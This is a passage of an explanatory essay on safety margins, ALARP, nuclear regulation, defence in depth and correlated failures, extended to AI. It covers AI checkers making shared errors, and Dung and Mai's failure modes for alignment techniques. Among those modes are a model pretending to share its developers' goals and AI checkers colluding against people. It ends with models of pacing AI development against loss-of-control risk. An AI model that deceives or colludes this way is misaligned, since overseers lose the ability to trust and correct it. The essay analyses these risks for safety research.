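A probabilist could try to quantify that doubt. Suppose, using invented figures, that the analysis gives a one-in-a-million chance of sinking, but there is a 10% chance that it has missed something and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the original estimate, and the cost per life saved falls to about $10 million. If the chance of such a mistake is only 1%, the cost is about $91 million. Nobody has the evidence to choose between 1% and 10%. This lack of evidence is the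 strength of Hansson's argument, but an engineer can't use the argument to decide how many other precautions to take against mistakes.

Engineers can usually combine probabilistic design with safety factors. *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) treats the two as complementary, because probabilities help engineers set priorities and compare safety measures, while safety factors deal with dangers that have no meaningful probability. NASA's Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, describe a method in which engineers study how loads and strengths vary and use the results to set the factors. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, says that probabilistic design should in principle handle every uncertainty, but that in practice engineers still design separately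 for robustness.

Margins are only one kind of protection. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 safety principles into four groups: removing the hazard, keeping reserves, making failures safe, and following careful procedures. For instance, if engineers remove a fire hazard by replacing a flammable material with a fireproof one, they don't have to work out how much margin the flammable material would need.

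### When may an engineer stop?

British law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In a 1949 case against the National Coal Board, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer can leave out a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a staff guide from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 is not.

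Inspectors usually settle less obvious cases by asking whether the employer follows established good practice. When a technology is too new for that, the employer has to compare costs with benefits directly. A measure is required unless

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.

HSE has no formula for the disproportion factor. As rules of thumb, its nuclear inspectors have used factors of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

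HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with 25 years left to run and a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year. It calculates the benefit of removing that danger by multiplying the value of each harm, using 2003 values, by its probability over the plant's life.

| Harm | People affected | Value per person | Benefit of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
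| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

With a disproportion factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. The amount is this low, even though an explosion would kill 20 people, because the plant has only a 0.025% chance of exploding in its remaining life.

The answer depends heavily on that probability. A measure that cost £200,000 would be required if the chance of an explosion were above about 1 in 46,000 a year. HSE warns that estimates like these can be wrong by a factor of three or more, enough to change the decision. It therefore doesn't accept a cost comparison as the whole argument, or as a reason to ignore good practice. Aven's *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles* likewise lists as a myth the idea that such comparisons can verify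 ALARP.

### What does too much caution cost?

Nuclear power provides the most disputed evidence. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, which the economist John Fingleton led for the British government, calls the UK the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and attributes much of the high cost to regulation (Fingleton, 2025).

One of its examples is the radiation target for people living near a nuclear site. ONR's guidance starts from an annual risk of death of one in a million, which it considers broadly acceptable. It assumes that each sievert of radiation adds 5% to a person's risk of fatal cancer, and that the risk stays proportional at very low doses. The target is therefore

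0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year.

The average person in Britain receives 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. The legal limit on the public's exposure from nuclear work is 1 millisievert a year. Officially, 0.02 millisieverts is only the level below which inspectors need not look further, but Fingleton found that companies and regulators treat it as a goal.

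During the British assessment of a Japanese reactor design, the developers added expensive air filters that reduced radiation exposure by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If that means the limit for the public, the filters lower a person's annual risk of death by about 1 in 200 million. At HSE's 2003 value for preventing a cancer death, that is worth about a penny per person per year. Inspectors also challenged the position of the reactor's spent fuel pool. One alternative needed a ramp structure 230 metres long, and some would have increased the risk. The regulator accepted the original design after a long and costly delay.

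According to Fingleton, companies add extra safety features because they expect this to be less trouble than arguing with the regulator. Inspectors may then treat the feature as good practice and expect it in the next plant. Targets can tighten in the same way. Regulators lowered the dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the harm from radiation had hardly changed. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, did argue with regulators, and saved about £94 million and nine months when they accepted less demanding earthquake protection for a new building.

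These cases show that some precautions cost far more than they are worth. They do not show how much of the total cost is due to safety rules, because Fingleton selected them from evidence that remains largely unpublished and does not break down the cost of a whole power station. Other causes are clearly important. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) notes that work on the next plant, Hinkley Point C, began 22 years after Sizewell B, the country's newest completed reactor, started operating. Most of the skilled workers had retired, changed industries or gone abroad, so the country had to train replacements. Some regulatory costs are also unrelated to nuclear safety. The measures required to protect fish at Hinkley Point C cost more than $926 million, according to *Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development* (Carbonez, 2026).

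In *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026), University of Sussex researchers Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone argue that the case for deregulation rests on assumption, plays down safety risks and never compares nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. They also suspect that the government wants a civil nuclear industry partly to support its submarine programme. The comparison with alternatives matters for deciding whether to build nuclear plants at all, but it has less bearing on whether a plant that is going ahead needs filters with almost no benefit.

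The government has accepted Fingleton's recommendations in principle and plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in law. Courts have treated the phrase inconsistently, and one Supreme Court judge called it an unjustified addition to the statute. A new definition could affect employers well beyond the nuclear industry (Nail, 2025, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*). The government intended to finish this work by the end of 2026, but *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that by late September only 10 of the 47 recommendations had progressed significantly, and new definitions of acceptable risk were more than 90 days late.

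## When do several layers of protection fail together?

When a failure would be catastrophic, engineers rarely rely on a single barrier, however large its safety margin. They add redundancy, which means having more than one component that can do the same job. Someone with an early flight might set two alarm clocks in case one breaks. But if both run on mains electricity, a power cut will stop them both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or shared weakness disables several protections at once. Diversity, or doing the same job in different ways, makes such failures less likely. Replacing one of the clocks with a wind-up model would protect the traveller against a power cut, but not against having noted the wrong day for the flight.

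Defence in depth means successive layers of protection, each meant to hold if the one before it fails. The nuclear industry had long used the idea before an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first described its five levels in 1988, as Yllera (2017) notes in *Assessment of Defence in Depth*. NEI Magazine lists the aims of the levels, shown here with a typical example of each.

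| Level | Aim | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent departures from normal operation | Careful design and construction |
| 2 | Detect and control them | Controls that correct a rising temperature |
| 3 | Prevent damage to the reactor core | Emergency cooling |
| 4 | Limit the consequences of an accident | A sealed building around the reactor |
| 5 | Limit the harm from radiation | Evacuation |

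Redundancy can strengthen a single level, whereas depth adds a different kind of protection. A plant that needs only one of its five emergency pumps can lose the other four, but the pumps can't protect people nearby once radioactive material has escaped. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) sets out a method for checking all five levels, in which engineers list what could stop each safety function from working and how that could happen.

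### How much do extra layers help?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. Suppose an accident happens only if all ten fail at once. If they fail independently, the chance is

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001,

or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly linked, so that whenever one fails they all do, the chance is 10%. That is ten times worse than the single technique, and nine of the ten layers have achieved nothing.

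Most protections fall somewhere between these extremes. Reliability engineers often describe them with the beta-factor model. Let *Q* be the chance that any one layer fails, and let *β* be the share of its failures that come from a cause disabling every layer at once. The chance that all *n* layers fail is then approximately

*P*(*n*) = *βQ* + [(1 − *β*)*Q*]ⁿ.

The first term is the chance of the shared cause, and the second is the chance that all the layers happen to fail separately. The table assumes that each layer fails 10% of the time.

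| Layers | Nothing shared | 5% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.40% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.51% | 1.01% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.50% | 1.00% |

If each layer fails 10% of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared by all the layers, adding layers can't bring the chance that they all fail below 1%. With three layers in place, a fourth would barely reduce this risk, but finding and removing half of the shared causes would nearly halve it.

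Very small calculated risks depend almost entirely on the assumption that the layers share no cause of failure. If an event with a one-in-a-million chance could disable all ten layers, they would all fail together ten thousand times as often as the independent calculation suggests. Nobody could run enough tests to detect the difference. The beta-factor model gives a planner a better first estimate than multiplying the failure rates together, but it is crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every layer. Some causes disable only two or three, and a layer that works in a different way may escape.

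### Separate teams, shared mistakes

Software engineers once hoped to get independent layers by having separate teams write the same program. In this method, called N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently.

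*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students did not communicate with one another, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million cases and found that they failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in certain geometric calculations. Separating the students did not prevent these shared mistakes, because they all found the same parts of the task hard.

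Supporters of N-version programming criticized Knight and Leveson's result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers answered that they had examined only one aspect of the method, whether failures were statistically independent. Programs that share some failures can still be more reliable together than alone.

Ron and colleagues found this when they repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Agents from several companies wrote 48 working programs in three programming languages. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected by chance. Many of the programs contained the same error. The task required the smallest circle enclosing three points, but these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

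Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. Voting was less effective against the shared error, and some groups of three failed 419 times. Also, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so anyone able to recognise one of those would not have needed voting.

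*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming problems. Combining five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That was less than half of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all the programs.

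### One flood, twelve generators

The backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan shared a location. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the generators took over as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami far higher than the plant was designed to withstand hit the site, and only one of the thirteen generators kept supplying power. If each had a 1% chance of failing on its own (an invented figure), the probability of twelve independent failures would be one in a trillion trillion.

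The plant had some diversity in its generators. Most needed seawater for cooling, but a few used air. The flood didn't reach two of the air-cooled generators, but they were useless because their switchboards were in a basement that filled with water.

The flood also weakened several levels of defence at once. Without power, operators lost emergency cooling and many of their instruments, and they struggled to release pressure from the buildings meant to contain an accident. Three reactor cores melted. Outside the plant, damaged roads and communications slowed the emergency response. SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) lists independence between the levels and larger margins against natural hazards among the lessons of the accident.

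### Can a backup make things worse?

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guarding nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that adding protection can reduce safety.

Every new component can cause an accident as well as prevent one. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that designers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Suppose that each layer in the earlier example also has a 0.2% chance of starting an accident that the others cannot stop. If a tenth of failures are shared, the total risk is about 2.2% with two layers and 1.7% with three, but it rises to 1.8% with four because the fourth layer adds more risk than it removes.

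People may also take less care when they know that someone else is checking. A reviewer working alone might miss 10% of dangerous faults. If a second reviewer is added and both relax so much that each misses 32%, together they still miss about 10%, even if their mistakes are independent.

Finally, protection encourages risk-taking. In January 1986, the company that built the space shuttle's boosters advised NASA against launching *Challenger* in very cold weather. It then changed its mind, partly because each joint had a backup rubber seal. The cold stiffened both seals, and seven astronauts died. An AI company might release dangerous models more often because it has added another monitor. In the beta-factor example, a third layer cuts the chance of an accident from 1.8% to 1.1% per release, but a company that then made 1.7 times as many such releases would have as many accidents as before.

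Sagan explains how redundancy can backfire, but not how often it does. A twin-engine airliner is plainly safer over an ocean than a single-engine one. His argument is still a good reason to ask, before adding a layer of protection, what new accidents it could cause and who will behave differently once it exists.

### Seven alignment techniques and what could defeat them

AI developers increasingly describe their safety work as defence in depth. Dung and Mai examine seven techniques for making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and ask whether these layers have different weaknesses.

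- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common.
- AI feedback: another AI does the rating, following principles that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outdo its teacher.
- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, and training rewards the one that convinces a human judge.
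- Representation engineering: researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it.
- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, then uses the combined result to train a stronger one.

They then consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail.

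- Cost: developers skip the technique because it is expensive or makes AI less capable. Dung and Mai call this price a safety tax.
- Leap: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: early in its development, a model begins pretending to share its developers' goals.
- Collusion: AIs that are supposed to check one another work together against people.
- Spread: training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other ways.
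- Checking: judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
- Generalisation: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in unfamiliar situations.

The table gives their verdicts, with "yes" where a technique is vulnerable.

| Technique | Cost | Leap | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
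| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The cheapest techniques share the most weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six, and human feedback has five of those, so a company that used all three would have three layers with five weaknesses in common. All three are cheap because they add little to the way companies already build models, which is to train on a vast amount of text and then adjust the result with examples and feedback. They therefore inherit the weaknesses of that process. They also all depend on checking work being easier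 than doing it.

Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid many of these problems by departing from the usual process, but that departure also has drawbacks. A Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than its competitors for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to break up every task. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies would accept these drawbacks, but suggest that publicly funded projects might.

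They think the most promising combination is debate and representation engineering. Debate could expose a deceptive model because its opponent gains by pointing out the deception, and mathematical results support this under idealised conditions. Debate would fail if the two debaters colluded or the human judge could not follow them. Representation engineering avoids both problems because researchers examine a model's internal activity directly. It is vulnerable to early deception, but debate is strongest there. Representation engineering requires few extra resources, and debate might require a moderate amount.

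These verdicts are expert judgement, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so it could stand for 2% or 90%. The table is also inconsistent with their text in places. It lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they write that AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. Their later discussion again counts it as vulnerable to deception, so the table is probably wrong there. With those two corrections, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two, compared with two for representation engineering in the table. For Scientist AI, they treat a leap in capability as a failure mode in the text but as unclear in the table.

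Another discrepancy affects the paper's main recommendation, which pairs representation engineering with debate. The table and detailed discussion list poor generalisation as a key weakness of representation engineering, because training might teach a model to deceive more effectively, but the conclusions mention only deception. Debate is also vulnerable to poor generalisation, so a model that learned to seem honest only in familiar situations could defeat both techniques. The pair is still a sensible research priority, but not a complete defence. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model, or that it can be combined with representation engineering.

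Scientist AI and representation engineering are another possible pair, though not one that Dung and Mai recommend. The table shows no confirmed weakness that the two share. But cost differs from the other failure modes. A second technique may catch a deceptive model that the first one misses, whereas if developers refuse to pay for Scientist AI, representation engineering is the only layer left.

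Dung and Mai's most useful general point is that a less reliable technique can be the better addition. To take invented figures, suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. One candidate for a second layer fails 5% of the time, but four-fifths of those failures occur when the existing safeguard has also failed, so both fail 4% of the time. Another candidate fails 20% of the time, but independently of the existing safeguard, so both fail only 2% of the time. If the company tested each candidate alone, it would choose the first, even though adding the second would leave half as many joint failures.

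### Do different models make the same errors?

Developers often use one AI to check another, but the two models' errors can overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, and that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

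Some measures exaggerate how similar AI models' errors are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions. It defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Because every forecaster faces the same outcome, two people who answered 50% to every question without thinking would have perfectly correlated errors.

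Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what a whole panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they contain about as much information as

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independence would predict less than one. When they were unanimous, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

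Some of those errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. By the same measure, a panel of ten people was equivalent to between 4 and 5.8 independent judges, so people also share errors, but less than these models do.

Average correlations between pairs do not determine how often every layer fails at once. Suppose that each of three safeguards fails 10% of the time and each pair fails together 1.8% of the time. All three might never fail together, if each pair's shared failures happen on different occasions, or they might fail together 1.8% of the time, if every pair's shared failures happen on the same occasions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves the general result and recommends measuring joint failure directly. All 67 models tested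 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems. Multiple-choice tests can hide such shared weaknesses because they allow lucky guesses. With 52 models and 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was right on every question, but when Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, there were ten that no model answered correctly.

Buying a checker from a different company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate is

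*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Across 15 models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' internal activity, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The formula helps explain this, because the shared rate also depends on each model's own error rate. If each model accepted a hypothetical 20% of false claims, the same drop in correlation would lower the shared rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting each model's error rate to 15% would lower it to 6.8%.

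Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester asks two models whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The test misses models that consistently choose the wrong answer, so passing it is weak evidence of safety.

Some evidence suggests that models can also fail independently. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 among a group of other models. In Kohli's panel, however, Claude and Gemini were the most closely correlated pair, at 0.60. The tasks differed, and the model versions may have too. A company therefore cannot assume that two models that fail independently on one task will do so on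 another, and should test them on the work they will check.

All of these experiments studied ordinary mistakes, and none tested whether models would deliberately cover for one another, the collusion that worries Dung and Mai. Low correlation on test questions would not protect against such collusion.

The value of several checkers also depends on how a company combines their answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the models that were right. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A safety system can make use of a single correct checker by stopping whenever any checker flags a problem. In *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025), Gutfraind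 and Bier similarly suggest screening a model's inputs and outputs with several different kinds of filter, and handing over to a person when something looks abnormal.

If any one checker can stop an action, adding checkers produces more false alarms. Suppose each checker wrongly objects to 2% of harmless actions (an invented figure), independently of the others. Fifteen checkers would stop 26% of harmless actions, and the people reviewing the alarms might soon start approving actions without looking at them. Three checkers would stop only 6% of harmless actions, and they could catch almost as many dangerous ones as fifteen. If each checker missed 10% of dangerous actions, and a tenth of those misses were shared by all the checkers, three would let through 1.07% of dangerous actions and fifteen would let through 1.00%.

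## What would a worst-case guarantee cost in AI development?

A company that adds AI checkers loses some useful work to false alarms, even if nothing dangerous happens. Optimisation researchers would count that loss as part of the "price of robustness", the performance a planner gives up in the expected case to gain protection in bad cases.

### How many things may go wrong at once?

The most cautious planner prepares for every uncertain input to take its worst value at the same time. That rarely happens, and preparing for it can be very expensive. In the early 2000s the operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a compromise in which the planner chooses a number, Γ (gamma), and prepares for up to Γ inputs to take their worst values at once. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) describes Γ as the budget of an imaginary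 adversary, who spends it attacking the plan.

Suppose a plan consists of several jobs. Job *i* normally takes *a*ᵢ hours but can take up to *d*ᵢ hours longer, and the planner has *B* hours in total. The plan can survive any Γ overruns if

Σᵢ *a*ᵢ + (sum of the Γ largest *d*ᵢ) ≤ *B*.

The price of that protection, as a share of what the planner could otherwise have achieved, is

price of robustness = 1 − (best result with Γ overruns ÷ best result with none).

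Imagine an agency that has 120 hours of expert time for inspecting AI systems. An inspection normally takes 10 hours but sometimes takes 15, and the agency has to promise a number of inspections in advance. The last column of the table assumes that each inspection has an independent 10% chance of overrunning. (All these figures are invented.)

| Overruns allowed for (Γ) | Inspections promised | Price of robustness | Chance of breaking the promise |
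|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0% | 72% |
| 2 | 11 | 8% | 9% |
| 4 | 10 | 17% | 0.16% |
| 6 | 9 | 25% | 3 in a million |
| 8 | 8 | 33% | 0 |

To allow for two overruns, the agency must give up one inspection, which removes most of the danger. Raising Γ from six to eight also means giving up one inspection, but reduces the danger by only three in a million. Each inspection given up therefore removes much less danger as Γ rises, and most agencies would stop raising it at about four.

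That advice fails if the overruns share a cause. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that a new kind of AI model defeats the agency's tools and makes every inspection overrun. Any promise of more than eight inspections then fails at least 2% of the time. Researchers usually assume the planner knows the right Γ, as *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* points out, but nobody knows it for AI.

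Governments that want to make AI development safer face a similar choice about an especially important unknown, the rate at which safety research reduces danger. They have to give up more to guard against a slower rate.

### Four ways to slow AI development

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI. The AI Futures Project responded with *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes four options the United States could adopt by itself.

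- Pause: companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which leaves none for improving their models.
- Minimum shares: at least 70% of computing power serves outside customers and at least 25% goes to safety research. Companies have to publish that research, so a company that used it to make AI more capable would share the benefit with its competitors.
- Older models: companies may use an AI model to help with AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
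- Risk cap: independent assessors with the same access as employees estimate each company's risk. The government requires it to stay below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month.

The group sees the pause as a stopgap. It thinks the risk cap would be best if a government could run it well, because companies could then comply by making their AI safer instead of only slowing its development. But the cap needs competent assessors who can resist pressure from the companies, and a malicious government could use the cap to punish a company it disliked.

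A 1% monthly risk is also very high. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would reach 40% after 17 months.

### Two promises and one unknown

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a government can promise both to keep the hazard rate under a cap and to delay no stage of AI development by more than 12 months. The hazard rate is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The 12 months represent the time a rival country would need to catch up.

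The model begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months, and the company's computing power doubles every six months. The model otherwise starts from the same assumptions as Gan's earlier model: capability research gets 50% of the computing power, safety research 5% and customers 45%, and the chance of permanently losing control of AI is 75%.

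Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which protects against the dangers of the current model and of every later one. The hazard rate is

*λ* = (*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × *e*^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the hazard from operating the current model, which accumulates every month the model exists. The other term is the hazard from advancing to a stronger model, which depends on how much capability rises but not on how long the rise takes. Both *h* and *k* increase as AI becomes more capable.

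Slowing AI development spreads the danger of each advance over more months without reducing the total. It also leaves people exposed to each model for longer. Extra time makes AI safer only if researchers use it to increase *S*. Each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves the hazard.

Nobody has measured how quickly *S* grows. Gan's main estimate, the "fitted" productivity, is that a month of safety research with 5% of the computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Returns diminish, so using all the computing power, which is 20 times as much, makes knowledge grow only 2.74 times as fast.

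The calculation then has four steps.

1. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap of 0.0492. (A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. At 2.82 a month, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be 94%.)
2. Dividing the hazard by 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, so the work takes 17.2 months.
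4. The company has 30 months: the usual 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay.

The company can therefore keep both promises only if

productivity ≥ 17.2 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.57 of the fitted value.

At 0.57, a month of ordinary safety research removes 4.8% of later hazard instead of 8.3%. If the true figure might be lower than that, the government can't guarantee that it will keep both promises, whatever rules it writes. It would have to accept more danger or more delay, or find a less dangerous way to build the final model.

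Even 0.57 is optimistic, because the calculation gives safety research all the computing power for 30 months and leaves none for developing the AI.

### Learn first, then develop

Gan's solution, "learn-then-replay", comes close to that limit. For the first year the company stops improving its AI and uses all its computing power for safety research. It then develops its AI along the original path, reaching every stage exactly a year late.

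Waiting makes development easier because the company's computing power quadruples in a year. Research that would have taken 50% of that power before the wait takes 12.5% after it, and the company can use the remaining 87.5% for safety. Customers get nothing until the 30 months are over.

Under this plan, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The required fraction is higher than 0.57 mainly because developing AI at the original speed adds as much hazard as operating it does, so the company needs one more halving.

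If customers get some of the computing power, the plan takes less from them but needs more productive research. The table shows three versions.

| Version of learn-then-replay | Lowest productivity at which it works | Catastrophe risk at fitted productivity | Five-year service value lost | Two-year service value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of learning, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% | 100% |
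| Cheapest version if productivity is at least the fitted value | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |
| A year of learning, then the usual 5% to safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |

At a productivity of 0.69, the first version leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a 75% chance at full speed, but the 75% is for the fitted productivity. At 0.69, the chance at full speed would be higher than 75%, so the comparison understates the benefit.

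The version that loses the least service value stops improving the AI for only 7.5 months. During development, it gives 21% of computing power to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. A government that knew research productivity was at least the fitted value could choose this version and lose 4.1% of service value instead of 13%. Guarding against less productive research therefore means losing about 9 percentage points more, although the plan that does so also reduces the risk from 8% to 2%.

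The loss of 13% looks small because computing power grows so fast that most of the five years' value comes at the end. Five years of full-speed service are worth 13.65 times as much as the first two. Companies and their customers would still have to survive 30 months without service. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling throughout, but a company with no customers would struggle to pay for it. The AI Futures Project's 70% minimum for customers is meant to avoid this by letting companies keep earning revenue.

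### What do the numbers rest on?

Like the earlier model's, this model's main numbers come from the AI Futures Project, which offered the 18 months, the 75% risk and the year's delay "for the sake of example". The project also guessed that a good risk cap could lower the chance of catastrophe to 40%. Gan fits the productivity of safety research to that guess by assuming that a 12-month pause with ordinary safety research would lower the risk to 40%.

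Other forecasters think catastrophe is much less likely. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%. Lowering the full-speed risk leaves the paper's productivity thresholds unchanged only because Gan lowers the cap in proportion. If the full-speed risk were 10% and the government kept the original cap, the final model's hazard would be only about 4.4 times the cap, and the necessary productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.21 of the fitted value. A government that wants a guarantee therefore has to settle both how dangerous AI is and how well safety research works.

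The deadline represents a rival that never reacts. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. If the rival needed only six months, the company would have 24 months instead of 30, and the necessary productivity would rise to 0.72. A real rival might speed up or slow down in response, which can make war or loss of control more likely.

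Gan also assumes that safety knowledge from early models applies fully to later ones. The table shows how changing this and other assumptions affects the two thresholds. Nobody knows whether any plan meets both guarantees between those thresholds.

| Assumption | No plan works below | Learn-then-replay works from |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months | 0.50 | 0.59 |
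| Safety research becomes three times as productive as AI improves | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Only half of safety knowledge carries over to the final model | 0.49 | 1.07 |

The last row is the most worrying. If half of the knowledge stops being useful as AI improves, spending a year learning first isn't enough to keep the promises, even at the fitted productivity. Methods for correcting a model that can only write code might well fail on one that outperforms experts at everything.

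If development takes 36 months, the strictest version needs less productive research, but customers lose 43% of five-year service value because they get no service for 48 months.

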